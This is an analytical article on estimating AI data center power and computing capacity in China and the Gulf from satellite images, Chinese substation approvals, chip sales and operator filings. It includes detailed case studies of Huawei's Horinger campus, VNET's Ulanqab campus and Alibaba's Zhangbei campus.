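# Mapping AI data centers in China and the Gulf without permits or grid filings

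## What permits reveal and what can replace them

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of servers whose chips train and run AI models. Large ones need a lot of electricity. A site with one gigawatt (GW) of capacity draws about as much as a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps an open database of such sites. No public database covers every AI data center, let alone the chips inside, so outsiders must work out a country's AI computing capacity site by site. They rely on permits and utility records in the United States, but mostly have to find other sources for China and the Gulf states.

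Much of the interest in mapping AI data centers comes from export controls. The United States limits the AI chips that companies may sell to China, and in November 2025 its Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Mapping data centers can help show whether the limits hold China back and whether exported chips are where the buyer promised. Other people want to compare countries. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. Such an argument needs national totals, but Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi found in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.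 A more speculative use is arms control. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that satellite images could help verify any future agreements between governments to limit AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency uses image analysts for nuclear safeguards.

### American records

The most informative American record is usually the air permit. Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and because these pollute the air, developers normally need permission to install them. For example, Virginia DEQ (2023), the state's environmental regulator, authorized Amazon Data Services to install 92 generators of 2,500 kilowatts each, four of 750 kilowatts and two temporary ones at four street addresses in Loudoun County. The permit gives researchers the owner, the location and 233 megawatts (MW) of permanent backup power. Applications often also include blueprints and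 the number of planned buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so outsiders can learn of later phases before construction starts. Building permits and local tax agreements can provide more details.

Permits also help researchers find sites. Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026) lists the site name, date and county for each permit, and its entry for the Amazon permit adds the site codes IAD-124 to IAD-127. Business Insider mapped 1,240 data centers by collecting generator permits from every state and matching each applicant to its parent company, according to *American Data Centers* (2025).

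A generator total is still only a hint about power demand. Developers often size the backup to carry the whole site at its peak, but some install much less, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI sites. Plans also change after a permit is issued, and builders do not always wait for one. In Covington, Georgia, a developer had installed 36 of its 37 planned diesel generators without an air permit, as Rives reported in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* (2026). State regulators acted only after local activists sent them aerial photographs. Rives also describes a federal proposal to stop requiring states to give public notice of minor air permits, which data centers often use, so less information about American sites may be public in future.

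Utilities sometimes publish information that permits lack. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, the local utility published an annotated satellite image showing an 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW substation. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from a third substation's size alone that it could also deliver about 150 MW, which was consistent with a utility statement about the site's power request.

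Grid-connection requests are much less useful for sizing a particular site. ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, was tracking requests from large electricity users for about 474 GW in June 2026, roughly 90% of it for data centers. The 99 AI sites that Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers worldwide have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW. Many of the projects in the Texas requests will not be built. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that industry experts suspect some companies of filing many requests and waiting to see which one succeeds. The operator often has little more than the megawatts, the timing and a rough location, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. The public gets mostly aggregates, and ERCOT's *March TAC Report* (2026) merges categories with fewer than five customers to protect their data.

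The main advantage of American records is that they can be checked against one another. Texas permits for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene cover 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*. Epoch AI used permits, company reports and counts of cooling equipment to produce six estimates of the site's power, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Few sites in China or the Gulf have enough data for six estimates.

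### What China publishes

Chinese authorities publish some records of this kind, including investment approvals, tenders (notices that invite bids to build or equip a facility), and environmental reviews of the substations that feed data centers. For example, the Datong Ecology and Environment Bureau's *Approval of the Volcano Cloud Taihang Computing Center Phase II 220 kV Project* (2025) covers a substation in Shanxi province with three transformers of 150 megavolt-amperes (MVA) each, two in use and one spare. It also gives the number of towers on the two power lines (28 and 100). Two working transformers can pass a little under 300 MW, which puts a rough ceiling on what the second phase can draw through that station. The owner, Volcano Cloud (Datong) Technology, then applied to expand, and its *Environmental Impact Report Form* (2026) gives the coordinates of the next substation to a thousandth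 of an arcsecond. In this case, an outsider can learn the owner, the place, a limit on power and a future phase, which is most of what a Virginia air permit offers.

Other Chinese records are less informative. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *List of Units for Energy Conservation Inspection* (2026) names individual data centers due for inspection and their owners, including a Tencent AI computing center, but doesn't indicate their size. The public version of Shanxi Zhongyun Zhigu Data Technology's *Environmental Impact Report Form* (2026), for another Datong campus, includes the town and industrial park but leaves the coordinates blank. Officials must also hold some energy figures even if no one publishes them, because the *Measures for Energy Conservation Review of Fixed-Asset Investment Projects* from the NDRC, China's main planning agency, require a company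 to get an official opinion on a project's energy consumption before construction starts.

China has no equivalent of Virginia's list, where one regulator puts every permit on one page. A researcher has to know roughly what to look for and search city and provincial websites in Chinese, and cannot conclude anything from a missing document.

The Gulf offers even less documentation. The Federation of American Scientists' two cases show the difference fairly well. In Memphis, the analyst could check satellite images against turbine permits and utility statements, but in the UAE the only other source was the developer's press releases.

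### From a site to computing capacity

Any estimate has to get through the same seven steps, with or without permits. Only the evidence changes.

| Step | Typical evidence in the United States | Substitutes in China and the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Find the site | Permit addresses, news | News, tenders, state computing programs, substation approvals, a search of satellite images |
| Establish what stands there | Building permits, site plans, images | Satellite images from successive dates |
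| Infer IT power | Generator lists, utility statements, cooling equipment | Cooling equipment; transformer ratings where a Chinese approval gives them |
| Infer the chips | Company disclosures, chip sales data | Chip sales data, tender specifications, announced purchases |
| Convert to computing capacity | Chip data sheets | Chip data sheets, manufacturers' disclosures |
| Decide whether it is running | Utility statements, regulatory filings, images | Vapor above cooling towers, turning fans, an end to construction |
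| Identify the user | Company announcements | Company announcements, tender notices, often a guess |

The first step already misses a lot of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Small or obscure sites are the most likely to be missing.

Sources report data center power in megawatts of either IT power or total facility power. IT power is the electrical power available to servers and network equipment, while total facility power also includes cooling and other overheads. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is total facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better information. The PUE that companies advertise is an average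 over time and tends to be slightly lower, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Both power figures describe capacity, and actual consumption typically averages 60 to 80% of it, according to Epoch AI.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity. One H100e is the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, or about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.5 H100e and Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 0.76, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The unit suits training better than running a finished model, because companies often run models with smaller number formats.

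Suppose a site has 140 MW of total facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4. Then:

- IT power is 140 / 1.4 = 100 MW.
- If one chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, the rest of the server and the network raise this by a factor of about 1.74 (the figure in Epoch AI's method), to 2.09 kilowatts per chip.
- 100 MW / 2.09 kilowatts gives room for about 48,000 chips.
- If they are B200s, the site has 48,000 × 2.5 = 120,000 H100e.

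The same number of Ascend 910C chips would provide about 36,000 H100e, less than a third as much, in a building that could look identical from above. For comparison, an early entry for Stargate Abilene in Epoch AI's *Records* lists 206 MW of IT power, 288 MW of facility power and about 255,000 H100e. These figures give a peak PUE of 1.4 and slightly more computing capacity per megawatt than in the example.

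Whether satellites can support this sort of arithmetic is disputed. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to extract from images, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They have a point about the chips, since satellites can't image them through a roof. An analyst has to infer them from who owns the site and what that owner could have bought at the time. Power is easier to estimate from images. Cooling equipment has to match the heat the site produces, so an analyst can estimate IT power by counting the cooling units visible from above, though with wide error bars.

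A finished building may also stand idle, so Cottier and Bye looked for water vapor above cooling towers and for the colored "ghosts" that a turning fan leaves in a satellite image. At Abilene, Epoch AI's analysts saw fewer parked cars beside the third and fourth buildings than beside the first two, and took this as a sign that the newer buildings were still starting up. None of these clues shows how heavily the chips are being used.

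A data center's user is often the last detail to become public, if it does at all, because one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent the computing time. Epoch AI names a user for only 71 of 96 sites and grades each name as confident, likely or speculative. Most of those sites are in the United States, so permits do not close this gap either.

### What shows from above

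Analysts rely mostly on two kinds of satellite image. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with pixels 10 meters across. These can show when land was cleared and when a roof appeared, but they are too coarse for counting equipment. The cooling fans at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, are 5.5 meters wide, which is smaller than a single pixel. High-resolution commercial images have pixels of roughly 30 to 50 centimeters, so the same fan spans 11 pixels or more. Counting the smaller fans on air-cooled chillers generally requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Google Earth has older high-resolution images for free, but only for certain dates. It makes sense to follow construction with Sentinel-2 and buy a high-resolution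 image once there is equipment to count.

Epoch AI uses a combination of three features to tell an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The first is external cooling, usually rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. The second is backup generators, which are also rectangular but stand in neat rows along the walls and have no visible fans, though they may have exhaust stacks. The third is a substation, which in the United States usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. A huge building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The test can miss some AI data centers, because Amazon's standard design has no obvious outside fans but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

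Abroad, the substation is the feature most often missing from images. In hot, dry countries such as the UAE, builders may put it indoors to control its temperature. The Federation of American Scientists mentions compact gas-insulated equipment and noise as two other possible reasons, which apply anywhere. In China, a substation often sits inside a plain rectangular building, and Epoch AI advises looking for the cables that come out of it. That works in Datong, where the substation is fully indoors but the power lines run overhead on towers. It may not work in Nantong, in Jiangsu province, where Alibaba planned a data center substation with indoor transformers and with cable instead of overhead wire for both supply lines. An image there might show only a roof. The Nantong Ecology and Environment Bureau's *Notice of Proposed Approvals for Power Transmission Projects* (2021), however, lists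 all six transformers, totaling 440 MVA.

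## Huawei's Horinger campus: estimating power from cooling equipment

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, runs a data center campus in the Horinger New Area, a development zone on the southern outskirts of Hohhot, Inner Mongolia's capital. Work began in October 2023, and China Daily's *Huawei Cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* described the planned campus as Huawei's biggest computing hub in North China. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated that the part already running has a capacity of about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

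Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the directory entry with the detailed timeline, estimates the site's power from cooling equipment visible on satellite images and its chips from estimates of Huawei's sales. Company disclosures and a local government notice filled some gaps. The entry lists no air permit or transformer rating among its evidence, so Horinger is a fairly pure test of what an analyst can learn from cooling equipment.

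### Choosing the buildings

The campus has three zones, West, South and North, built on land cleared of villages. All three contain nearly identical three-story buildings, so the equipment on a building's roof is a better guide to what is inside than the building's shape. In an image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and several small chillers, while its neighbor has no cooling equipment that Cottier and Bye could make out. Two buildings in the South zone have many more cooling towers and chillers.

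Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so a building with little cooling capacity is unlikely to hold many AI chips. The cooling equipment in the North zone had also not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that installation was still under way when the image was taken. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded the North zone and kept four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South.

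Heavy cooling doesn't prove that a building is for AI, so Cottier and Bye also rely on Huawei documents that mention "hypernode" servers at the campus. These servers link many chips into one system and are meant mainly for training and running large models. But they think the campus probably serves a mix of customers, and any ordinary cloud servers in the four buildings would make the AI estimate too high.

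### From fans to megawatts

Horinger has cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. In a cooling tower, a fan pulls air through the building's warm water, and a little of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine with fans that blow the heat straight into the air.

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and looked for relationships between their visible features and the heat they can remove. Chillers and towers get separate models. For a chiller the main clue is the number of fans. Other clues include the diameter of the fans and the floor space that the whole unit takes up. Once the analyst has a capacity for each unit, the rest is simple:

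- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power. It is higher than 1 because power supplies and lighting give off heat too, but lower than the peak PUE.

Google's data center in Omaha shows how well this can work. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans. Epoch AI's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the site states the capacity in gallons of water per minute, 144,480 in all. By the industry's rule of thumb, every three gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies:

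- 144,480 / 3 = 48,160 units of 4,396 watts
- 48,160 × 4,396 watts = about 212 MW

The model is within 1% of this.

The model gives 286 MW of IT power for the four Horinger buildings. If the peak PUE is 1.4, the cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.4, so the equipment on site can remove between 286 and 400 MW of heat, about as much as 10 to 13 of the Omaha towers.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, this means a one in five chance that the true value lies outside the range of about 204 to 400 MW. Based on product specifications, the error could be even larger, because a cooling tower's real capacity can be as much as double or as little as half the model's prediction, depending on conditions such as water temperature and weather. At Horinger, that would mean anything from 143 to 572 MW.

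Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice, but it has had few chances to check. It obtained a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and both times the model was almost exactly right. In other cases it compared the model with a less certain reference value, such as an IT power inferred from a known number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The largest error was higher before that tuning.

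None of the checks Epoch AI describes was in China, and the only ground-truth case it names is Omaha. Chinese builders may choose different equipment or install more spare units in case one fails, though there is no particular reason to think that a Chinese cooling tower removes more or less heat than an American one of the same size. The factor of 1.4 comes from a database of mostly American sites and could be too optimistic for Horinger.

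Misidentifying the equipment is probably a bigger risk than misjudging its size. Epoch AI's cooling tower model estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. This mistake is less likely at Horinger, because one image seems to show condensed water vapor above some of the towers, which dry equipment wouldn't produce.

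New cooling designs could still make power harder to estimate elsewhere in the region. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus in nearby Ulanqab whose cooling design has no central chillers. A model fitted to today's standard products may need new data for a site like that.

### Allowing for empty racks

The 286 MW figure describes what the buildings could support if they were full. Epoch AI assumes that they aren't, and multiplies by a reported rack occupancy of about 76%:

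- 286 MW × 0.76 = about 217 MW

The directory entry gives 216 MW, a difference that comes from rounding. One of the four buildings wasn't yet running in August 2026, so the operating IT power was about 170 MW.

The 76% figure describes the whole Horinger New Area, and I would want to know where it comes from before trusting it much.

Hohhot has 62 data centers, most in or around that zone, and their owners include telecom operators and 16 financial institutions (*Inner Mongolia Daily*, *Hohhot: Green Power Builds the Cloud*, 2026). A bank's half-empty server hall lowers the average occupancy regardless of how full Huawei's halls are. Occupancy is also measured in racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, and an AI rack can draw many times as much power as an ordinary one.

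The three running buildings would use about 224 MW and provide about 107,000 H100e if they were full, or about 53,000 H100e if they were half full. Both results lie inside the published interval. Epoch AI's general formulas contain no term for occupancy, so anyone comparing Horinger with another site should check whether the other figure is also discounted for partial occupancy.

### Signs that a building is running

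Before looking for signs of operation, Cottier and Bye checked that each building looked finished from outside, with cooling units, backup generators and parking areas in place and no construction under way. A finished exterior is necessary but far from sufficient evidence that a building is operating. For *72 Hours in Ulanqab*, the reporters Liu and Li (2026) walked around a campus of about 13 hectares with five large four-story buildings and found no GPUs inside. There were no guards, although an alarm went off when they approached the gate, and cranes were still at work further back. An analyst who looked only at the five buildings could easily have counted them as capacity.

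Water vapor is better evidence, because it shows that warm water is passing through a tower. It is easiest to see in cold air, so a lack of vapor would mean much less in August than in March. The Horinger image with vapor, from March 5, 2026, shows it above Building 1 in the West zone. Epoch AI's entry for the same day records no vapor above Building 4 in the South zone, where a crane was still standing. The weather was presumably the same in both zones, so the contrast suggests that Building 4 wasn't fully running yet.

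The colored ghosts appear because many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, and software then combines the colors into one image. A roof lines up across the colors, but a fan blade moves between them and leaves colored smears. Epoch AI saw these smears on some of the cooling tower fans at Buildings 1, 4 and 5. They are good evidence that the fans were turning, though operators also run the cooling to test it before all the servers arrive. Stationary fans are harder to interpret, because some of the cooling equipment may be off while the servers are running. Data centers in Hohhot can use cold outside air on more than 200 days a year, according to the *Inner Mongolia Daily*.

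Parked cars are the weakest sign that a building is running. Epoch AI noted some in front of Building 4 in May 2026. A campus manager in Ulanqab told Liu and Li that a finished building needs fewer than 20 people to run and maintain it, whereas construction brings in thousands of workers. A few cars could belong to the staff of a running building or to a handful of technicians still installing racks.

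Building 2, in the West zone, showed no visible signs of operation. The local government announced that the building had finished its "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026, and called this a critical step toward operation. Epoch AI treats the filing as the end of structural work and allows three more months for installing the servers, so it expects the building to start operating around December 22. The power estimate for Building 2 still depends on its cooling equipment.

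The timeline below shows how the total grows. The power figures already include the 76% adjustment.

| Building | Zone | Evidence | Date in the timeline | Added IT power | Total IT power | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | Moving fans, later vapor | June 2025 | 42 MW | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | Moving fans, parked cars | May 2026 | 45 MW | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 5 | South | Moving fans | August 2026 | 83 MW | 170 MW | 81,000 |
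| 2 | West | Completion filing | December 2026 (expected) | 46 MW | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| 6 | South | Under construction | February 2028 (expected) | 135 MW | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The date for each running building is the date of the first image that shows convincing signs of operation. Building 5 still needed some work on May 12, 2026 and was running by August 18, so it could have started at any point between those dates.

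Building 5 also has a much higher power estimate than the other three buildings, even though all four look nearly identical. Dividing by 0.76 to undo the occupancy adjustment gives about 55 MW for Building 1, 59 MW for Building 4, 61 MW for Building 2 and 109 MW for Building 5. Building 5 may simply have more cooling equipment. China Mobile has two new buildings in the same New Area with a combined IT power of 120 MW, or 60 MW each, according to Yicai (2026), in *Expansion of the World's Largest Single Operator AI Computing Center Completed*. The estimates for three of Huawei's four buildings are close to that, which gives some support to the cooling model, although China Mobile's buildings may differ in size from Huawei's.

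### Which chips, and how many

Cottier and Bye inferred each building's chips from what Huawei was selling shortly before the building started operating. They assumed that a chip takes four months to get from sale to operation, slightly longer than the one quarter Epoch AI generally assumes. Building 1 was running by June 2025, so they dated its chips to about February 2025 or earlier. Huawei's sales up to then suggest a mix of Ascend 910Cs and older 910Bs, with more 910Cs. For the later buildings, they assumed only 910Cs.

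They then divided the IT power by the power needed per chip. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips in operation. Working backward, 170 MW divided by 113,000 chips is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Converting the chips to H100e gives:

- 105,000 × 0.76 = 79,800 H100e
- 8,000 × 0.34 = 2,720 H100e
- Total: about 82,500 H100e

The published figure is 81,000. The 2% gap is consistent with rounded inputs and much smaller than the uncertainty in the power estimate.

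The 910C's rating of 0.76 H100e comes from Huawei's disclosures, but another source supports it. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a Huawei system with 384 of these chips delivers 300 PFLOPS (300 million billion calculations per second) in a 16-bit format. That is 0.78 PFLOPS per chip. If the chip is twice as fast in 8-bit formats, as is usual, it reaches 1.56 PFLOPS, or 0.79 H100e.

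The power per chip is less certain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another Inner Mongolian campus, which Epoch AI thinks uses 910Cs, has 123,000 H100e on 221 MW. That is about 557 H100e per megawatt, compared with 476 at Horinger. The few 910Bs in Building 1 explain only a small part of the difference.

The assumption that Building 5 holds only 910Cs may also be wrong. Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's chip roadmap reports that a newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, and that Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of them that year. With a four-month delay, some could have reached Building 5 by August. The 950PR has the same computing silicon as the 950DT, which Epoch AI rates at about half an H100. If Building 5 held only 950PRs, and they needed as much power as Epoch AI's projection implies for the 950DT, the campus would have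 roughly 64,000 H100e instead of 81,000. Later buildings are more likely to contain 950PRs, since Building 2 would receive chips sold around August 2026.

### Checking the result against larger totals

Cottier and Bye checked whether Huawei had made enough chips to fill the site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. The 105,000 chips at Horinger would be almost 12% of that total, or about 11% of the slightly larger total sold by April, four months before the August image. Either share seems reasonable for one of Huawei's own flagship sites.

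This test is lenient, however. An estimate half as large would have put about 6% of the 910Cs sold by March at Horinger, and one twice as large about 23%, and neither would have looked absurd. The test becomes stricter with more sites. VNET's campus would need about 162,000 910Cs to reach its 123,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye expect Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which would take at least another 105,000. The three sites together would then hold about 40% of the 910Cs sold by March, or somewhat less if VNET received some of its chips later. That is still possible, but it leaves much less room for all three estimates to be too low.

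Local statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on Epoch AI's sales data. In August 2026 the *Inner Mongolia Daily* put Hohhot's AI computing capacity at 146,000 P, or 146 EFLOPS, where one P is a million billion calculations per second. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus alone has 160 EFLOPS in 8-bit formats, which is more than the newspaper's figure for the whole city, but the newspaper doesn't state which number format it used.

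The two figures can be consistent if the city measures computing capacity at 16-bit precision, which it probably does. *Observations on Hohhot's Green Computing Industry* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a China Mobile center in the same New Area has about 20,000 AI cards and 6.7 EFLOPS. That is 0.34 PFLOPS per card, about what a 910B delivers at 16-bit precision. By the same measure, Huawei's campus has about 80 EFLOPS, or 55% of the city's total.

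That share is large but plausible. The top of the published interval is less plausible. At 141,000 H100e, the campus would have about 140 EFLOPS in 16-bit, which together with China Mobile's 6.7 would account for the city's entire total, leaving nothing for other operators. If the official figure is complete, the true value is probably not near the upper end.

The growth in the city's AI capacity over the summer also hints at a lower number. Xinhua's figures imply about 120 EFLOPS in June, so the total rose by about 26 EFLOPS in two months. Building 5 alone should have added about 40 if it started in that period. This is only weak evidence, because officials may have counted part of the building earlier or left part of it for later, but its power estimate was already surprisingly high.

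Epoch AI's directory also lists a capital cost of $6.4 billion, but this isn't a further check on the 170 MW estimate because Epoch AI calculates it from that estimate, at a flat $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. That rate may be too high for China. Tan and colleagues report that the first 120 MW of the campus they visited in Ulanqab cost a fifth of what it would have in the United States.

### The projection for 2028

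Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 141,000 H100e and 351 MW in early 2028. The match with the upper end of today's interval is a coincidence. Most of the growth after Building 2 comes from Building 6, the only new building under construction in August 2026. Work on Building 3 had not started, according to Epoch AI's entry for that month.

Building 6 has no finished cooling equipment to count, so the calculation runs in the opposite direction, from chips to power. The building can reportedly support 100,000 AI cards and will use Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT version, because of the timing, and applies the same occupancy as before:

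- 100,000 cards × 0.76 = 76,000 chips
- 76,000 × about 0.5 H100e = about 38,000 H100e

Adding this to the 104,000 H100e expected once Building 2 is running gives about 142,000, which matches the published 141,000 apart from rounding. The added 135 MW implies nearly 1.8 kilowatts per chip.

The projection depends heavily on one reported number, the 100,000 chips that Building 6 can support. Epoch AI generally trusts a power estimate more when it comes from a known quantity of chips, but these chips haven't been installed yet. Applying the New Area's current occupancy to a building that will open in 2028 is also a guess. With every rack in use, Building 6 would add about 50,000 H100e.

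The newer 950DT chips would provide less computing capacity per megawatt than the 910Cs already on site. Epoch AI notes that Huawei gave the 950 much smaller computing dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, probably because small dies are easier to make without defects at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The 950DT partly makes up for this with faster memory and support for 4-bit formats, which it runs twice as fast as 8-bit ones. H100e figures don't account for either improvement, so they understate how useful Building 6 would be for running trained models.

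The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the same chips at its own data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so DeepSeek and Building 6 together could take around three quarters of that. A shortage is less of a problem because Huawei has until 2028 to fill Building 6. By then it may also have the Ascend 960, which should be twice as fast as the 950. If the building could power and cool the same number of 960s, they would add about 76,000 H100e instead of 38,000.

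The opening date is an average of two estimates. Earlier Horinger buildings took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, and Epoch AI estimates 550 days for a similar building in Wuhu. The projection leaves out an unconfirmed second phase that could bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings.

### Compared with Colossus 2

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's campus, according to Cottier and Bye. Part of the gap comes from the chips. At the 2.09 kilowatts per chip used in the earlier example, 170 MW of Nvidia B200s would give the campus about 203,000 H100e, 2.5 times its current capacity. If Colossus 2's chips are about as efficient as B200s, the remaining factor of about 5.6 comes from its greater power.

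Cottier and Bye also write that Horinger has less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. This holds for their central estimate, and just about holds if all the racks are full, but it fails for the part of their interval above roughly 113,000 H100e. The broader claim that Horinger is far behind is much safer, because Colossus 2 would be eight times as large even if Horinger had 141,000 H100e, and more than 30 times as large if it had 36,000. The practical gap may be wider, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's less mature software to get less out of each chip than Nvidia's does.

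## Ulanqab and Zhangbei: when the chips and the tenant are unknown

At Horinger, Huawei owns the buildings and designs the chips. Most large data centers in Inner Mongolia work differently. An operator puts up the building and installs the racks, and a big internet company rents the space and brings its own servers, according to Xinhua's *How Did Inner Mongolia Rise in the Global Computing Race?* (2026). An analyst can still estimate power from the cooling equipment, but has much less evidence of which chips are installed and who uses them.

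VNET, a Nasdaq-listed Chinese data center operator, owns one such campus in the Bayin area of Ulanqab. Epoch AI estimates that it has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has a campus in Zhangbei, Hebei province. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that this campus has 169 MW, about three quarters as much power, but only 32,000 H100e, about a quarter as much computing capacity. Nearly all of this difference comes from an assumption about which chips each campus uses.

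### Dating VNET's buildings

Land clearing at VNET's campus began in March 2024. A satellite image from February 2025 showed five buildings with chillers in place but no finished roofs. Epoch AI used later images to estimate when each structure was completed, and added three months for fitting out the inside.

| Buildings | Structure complete | Assumed start | Added IT power | Total IT power | Total H100e |
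|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2025 | July 2025 | 38 MW | 38 MW | 21,000 |
| 2 and 5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | 133 MW | 171 MW | 94,000 |
| 4 | September 2025 | December 2025 | 50 MW | 221 MW | 123,000 |

At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for moving fans or water vapor before it counted a building as running. Its timeline for VNET's campus mentions neither, so the start dates depend on the three-month assumption.

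Three months is reasonable for the construction work. Liu and Li found that builders in Ulanqab often put up the shell and order the large equipment early. Once the customer has settled on a design and a delivery date, they can finish the electrical and mechanical work in two to three months. But that period starts with the customer's decision, which may come well after the roof is on, and ends when the rooms are ready for servers, which may be long before they are full. Customers of GDS, another large Chinese operator, take about 12 months on average to move in completely (Sean, 2026, *GDS Q3 2026*).

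Suppose VNET's customers also took 12 months, and filled each building at an even pace from Epoch AI's start date. By the end of June 2026, Building 1 would be full, Buildings 2 and 5 would be two thirds full, and Building 4 would be seven twelfths full:

- 38 + (133 × 8/12) + (50 × 7/12) = about 156 MW in use
- 156 MW × 557 H100e per megawatt = about 87,000 H100e

All four buildings would be full by December 2026, so a slow move-in would affect the campus's past capacity more than its current capacity.

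Zhou Yiguang, who is in charge of developing VNET's sites in Ulanqab, told Xinhua that the first part of the project was delivered and running in October 2024, nine months before Epoch AI's first start date. That is hard to reconcile with the unfinished roofs of February 2025. Zhou may have meant a different VNET site in the city, or only part of a building. The buildings may also be able to run before their roofs are finished. Epoch AI twice saw the rooftop cooling units in place before the roof was complete, so the "roof" could be a late addition that the servers don't need.

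The current total of 221 MW may be out of date too. Epoch AI gives no start date for Building 3, although it was getting its final roof in August 2025, at the same time as Building 4. If Building 3 is running and matches the average of the other four, the campus has about 276 MW. Epoch AI's most recent image is from May 2026, when Building 9 lacked only its roof. By October, Xinhua described nine completed buildings, with equipment going into two more. Some of those nine may not have servers yet, but the campus's built capacity is probably above 221 MW.

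### What VNET tells its investors

VNET publishes quarterly company-wide figures for its wholesale business, in which one customer rents a whole hall or building, but no separate total for Ulanqab. The table's figures for June 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 come from VNET (2026). Those for September 2025 come from Yahoo Finance's *Why ByteDance's Reported Data Center Order Could Be a Major Win*, and those for September 2026 come from Sean.

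| End of month | In service | Used by customers | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 674 MW | 511 MW | 76% |
| September 2025 | 783 MW | 582 MW | 74% |
| March 2026 | 907 MW | 687 MW | 76% |
| June 2026 | 1,007 MW | 744 MW | 74% |
| September 2026 | 1,127 MW | 797 MW | 71% |

VNET also reports the capacity customers have committed to under contract. In June 2026 this was 970 MW, or 96% of capacity in service. Using that figure as a measure of running servers would overstate their capacity by 226 MW.

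These figures are a check on Epoch AI's timeline. If the campus went from nothing in June 2025 to 221 MW in full use by December, VNET's total use should have grown by at least 221 MW. It grew by only 176 MW between June 2025 and March 2026, and some of that was presumably at other sites. Unless customers were leaving VNET's other data centers, either part of the Ulanqab campus opened before July 2025, as Zhou's account implies, or the four buildings were still partly empty in March. The 12-month calculation above gives about 101 MW in use at that point, which is well within the 176 MW increase.

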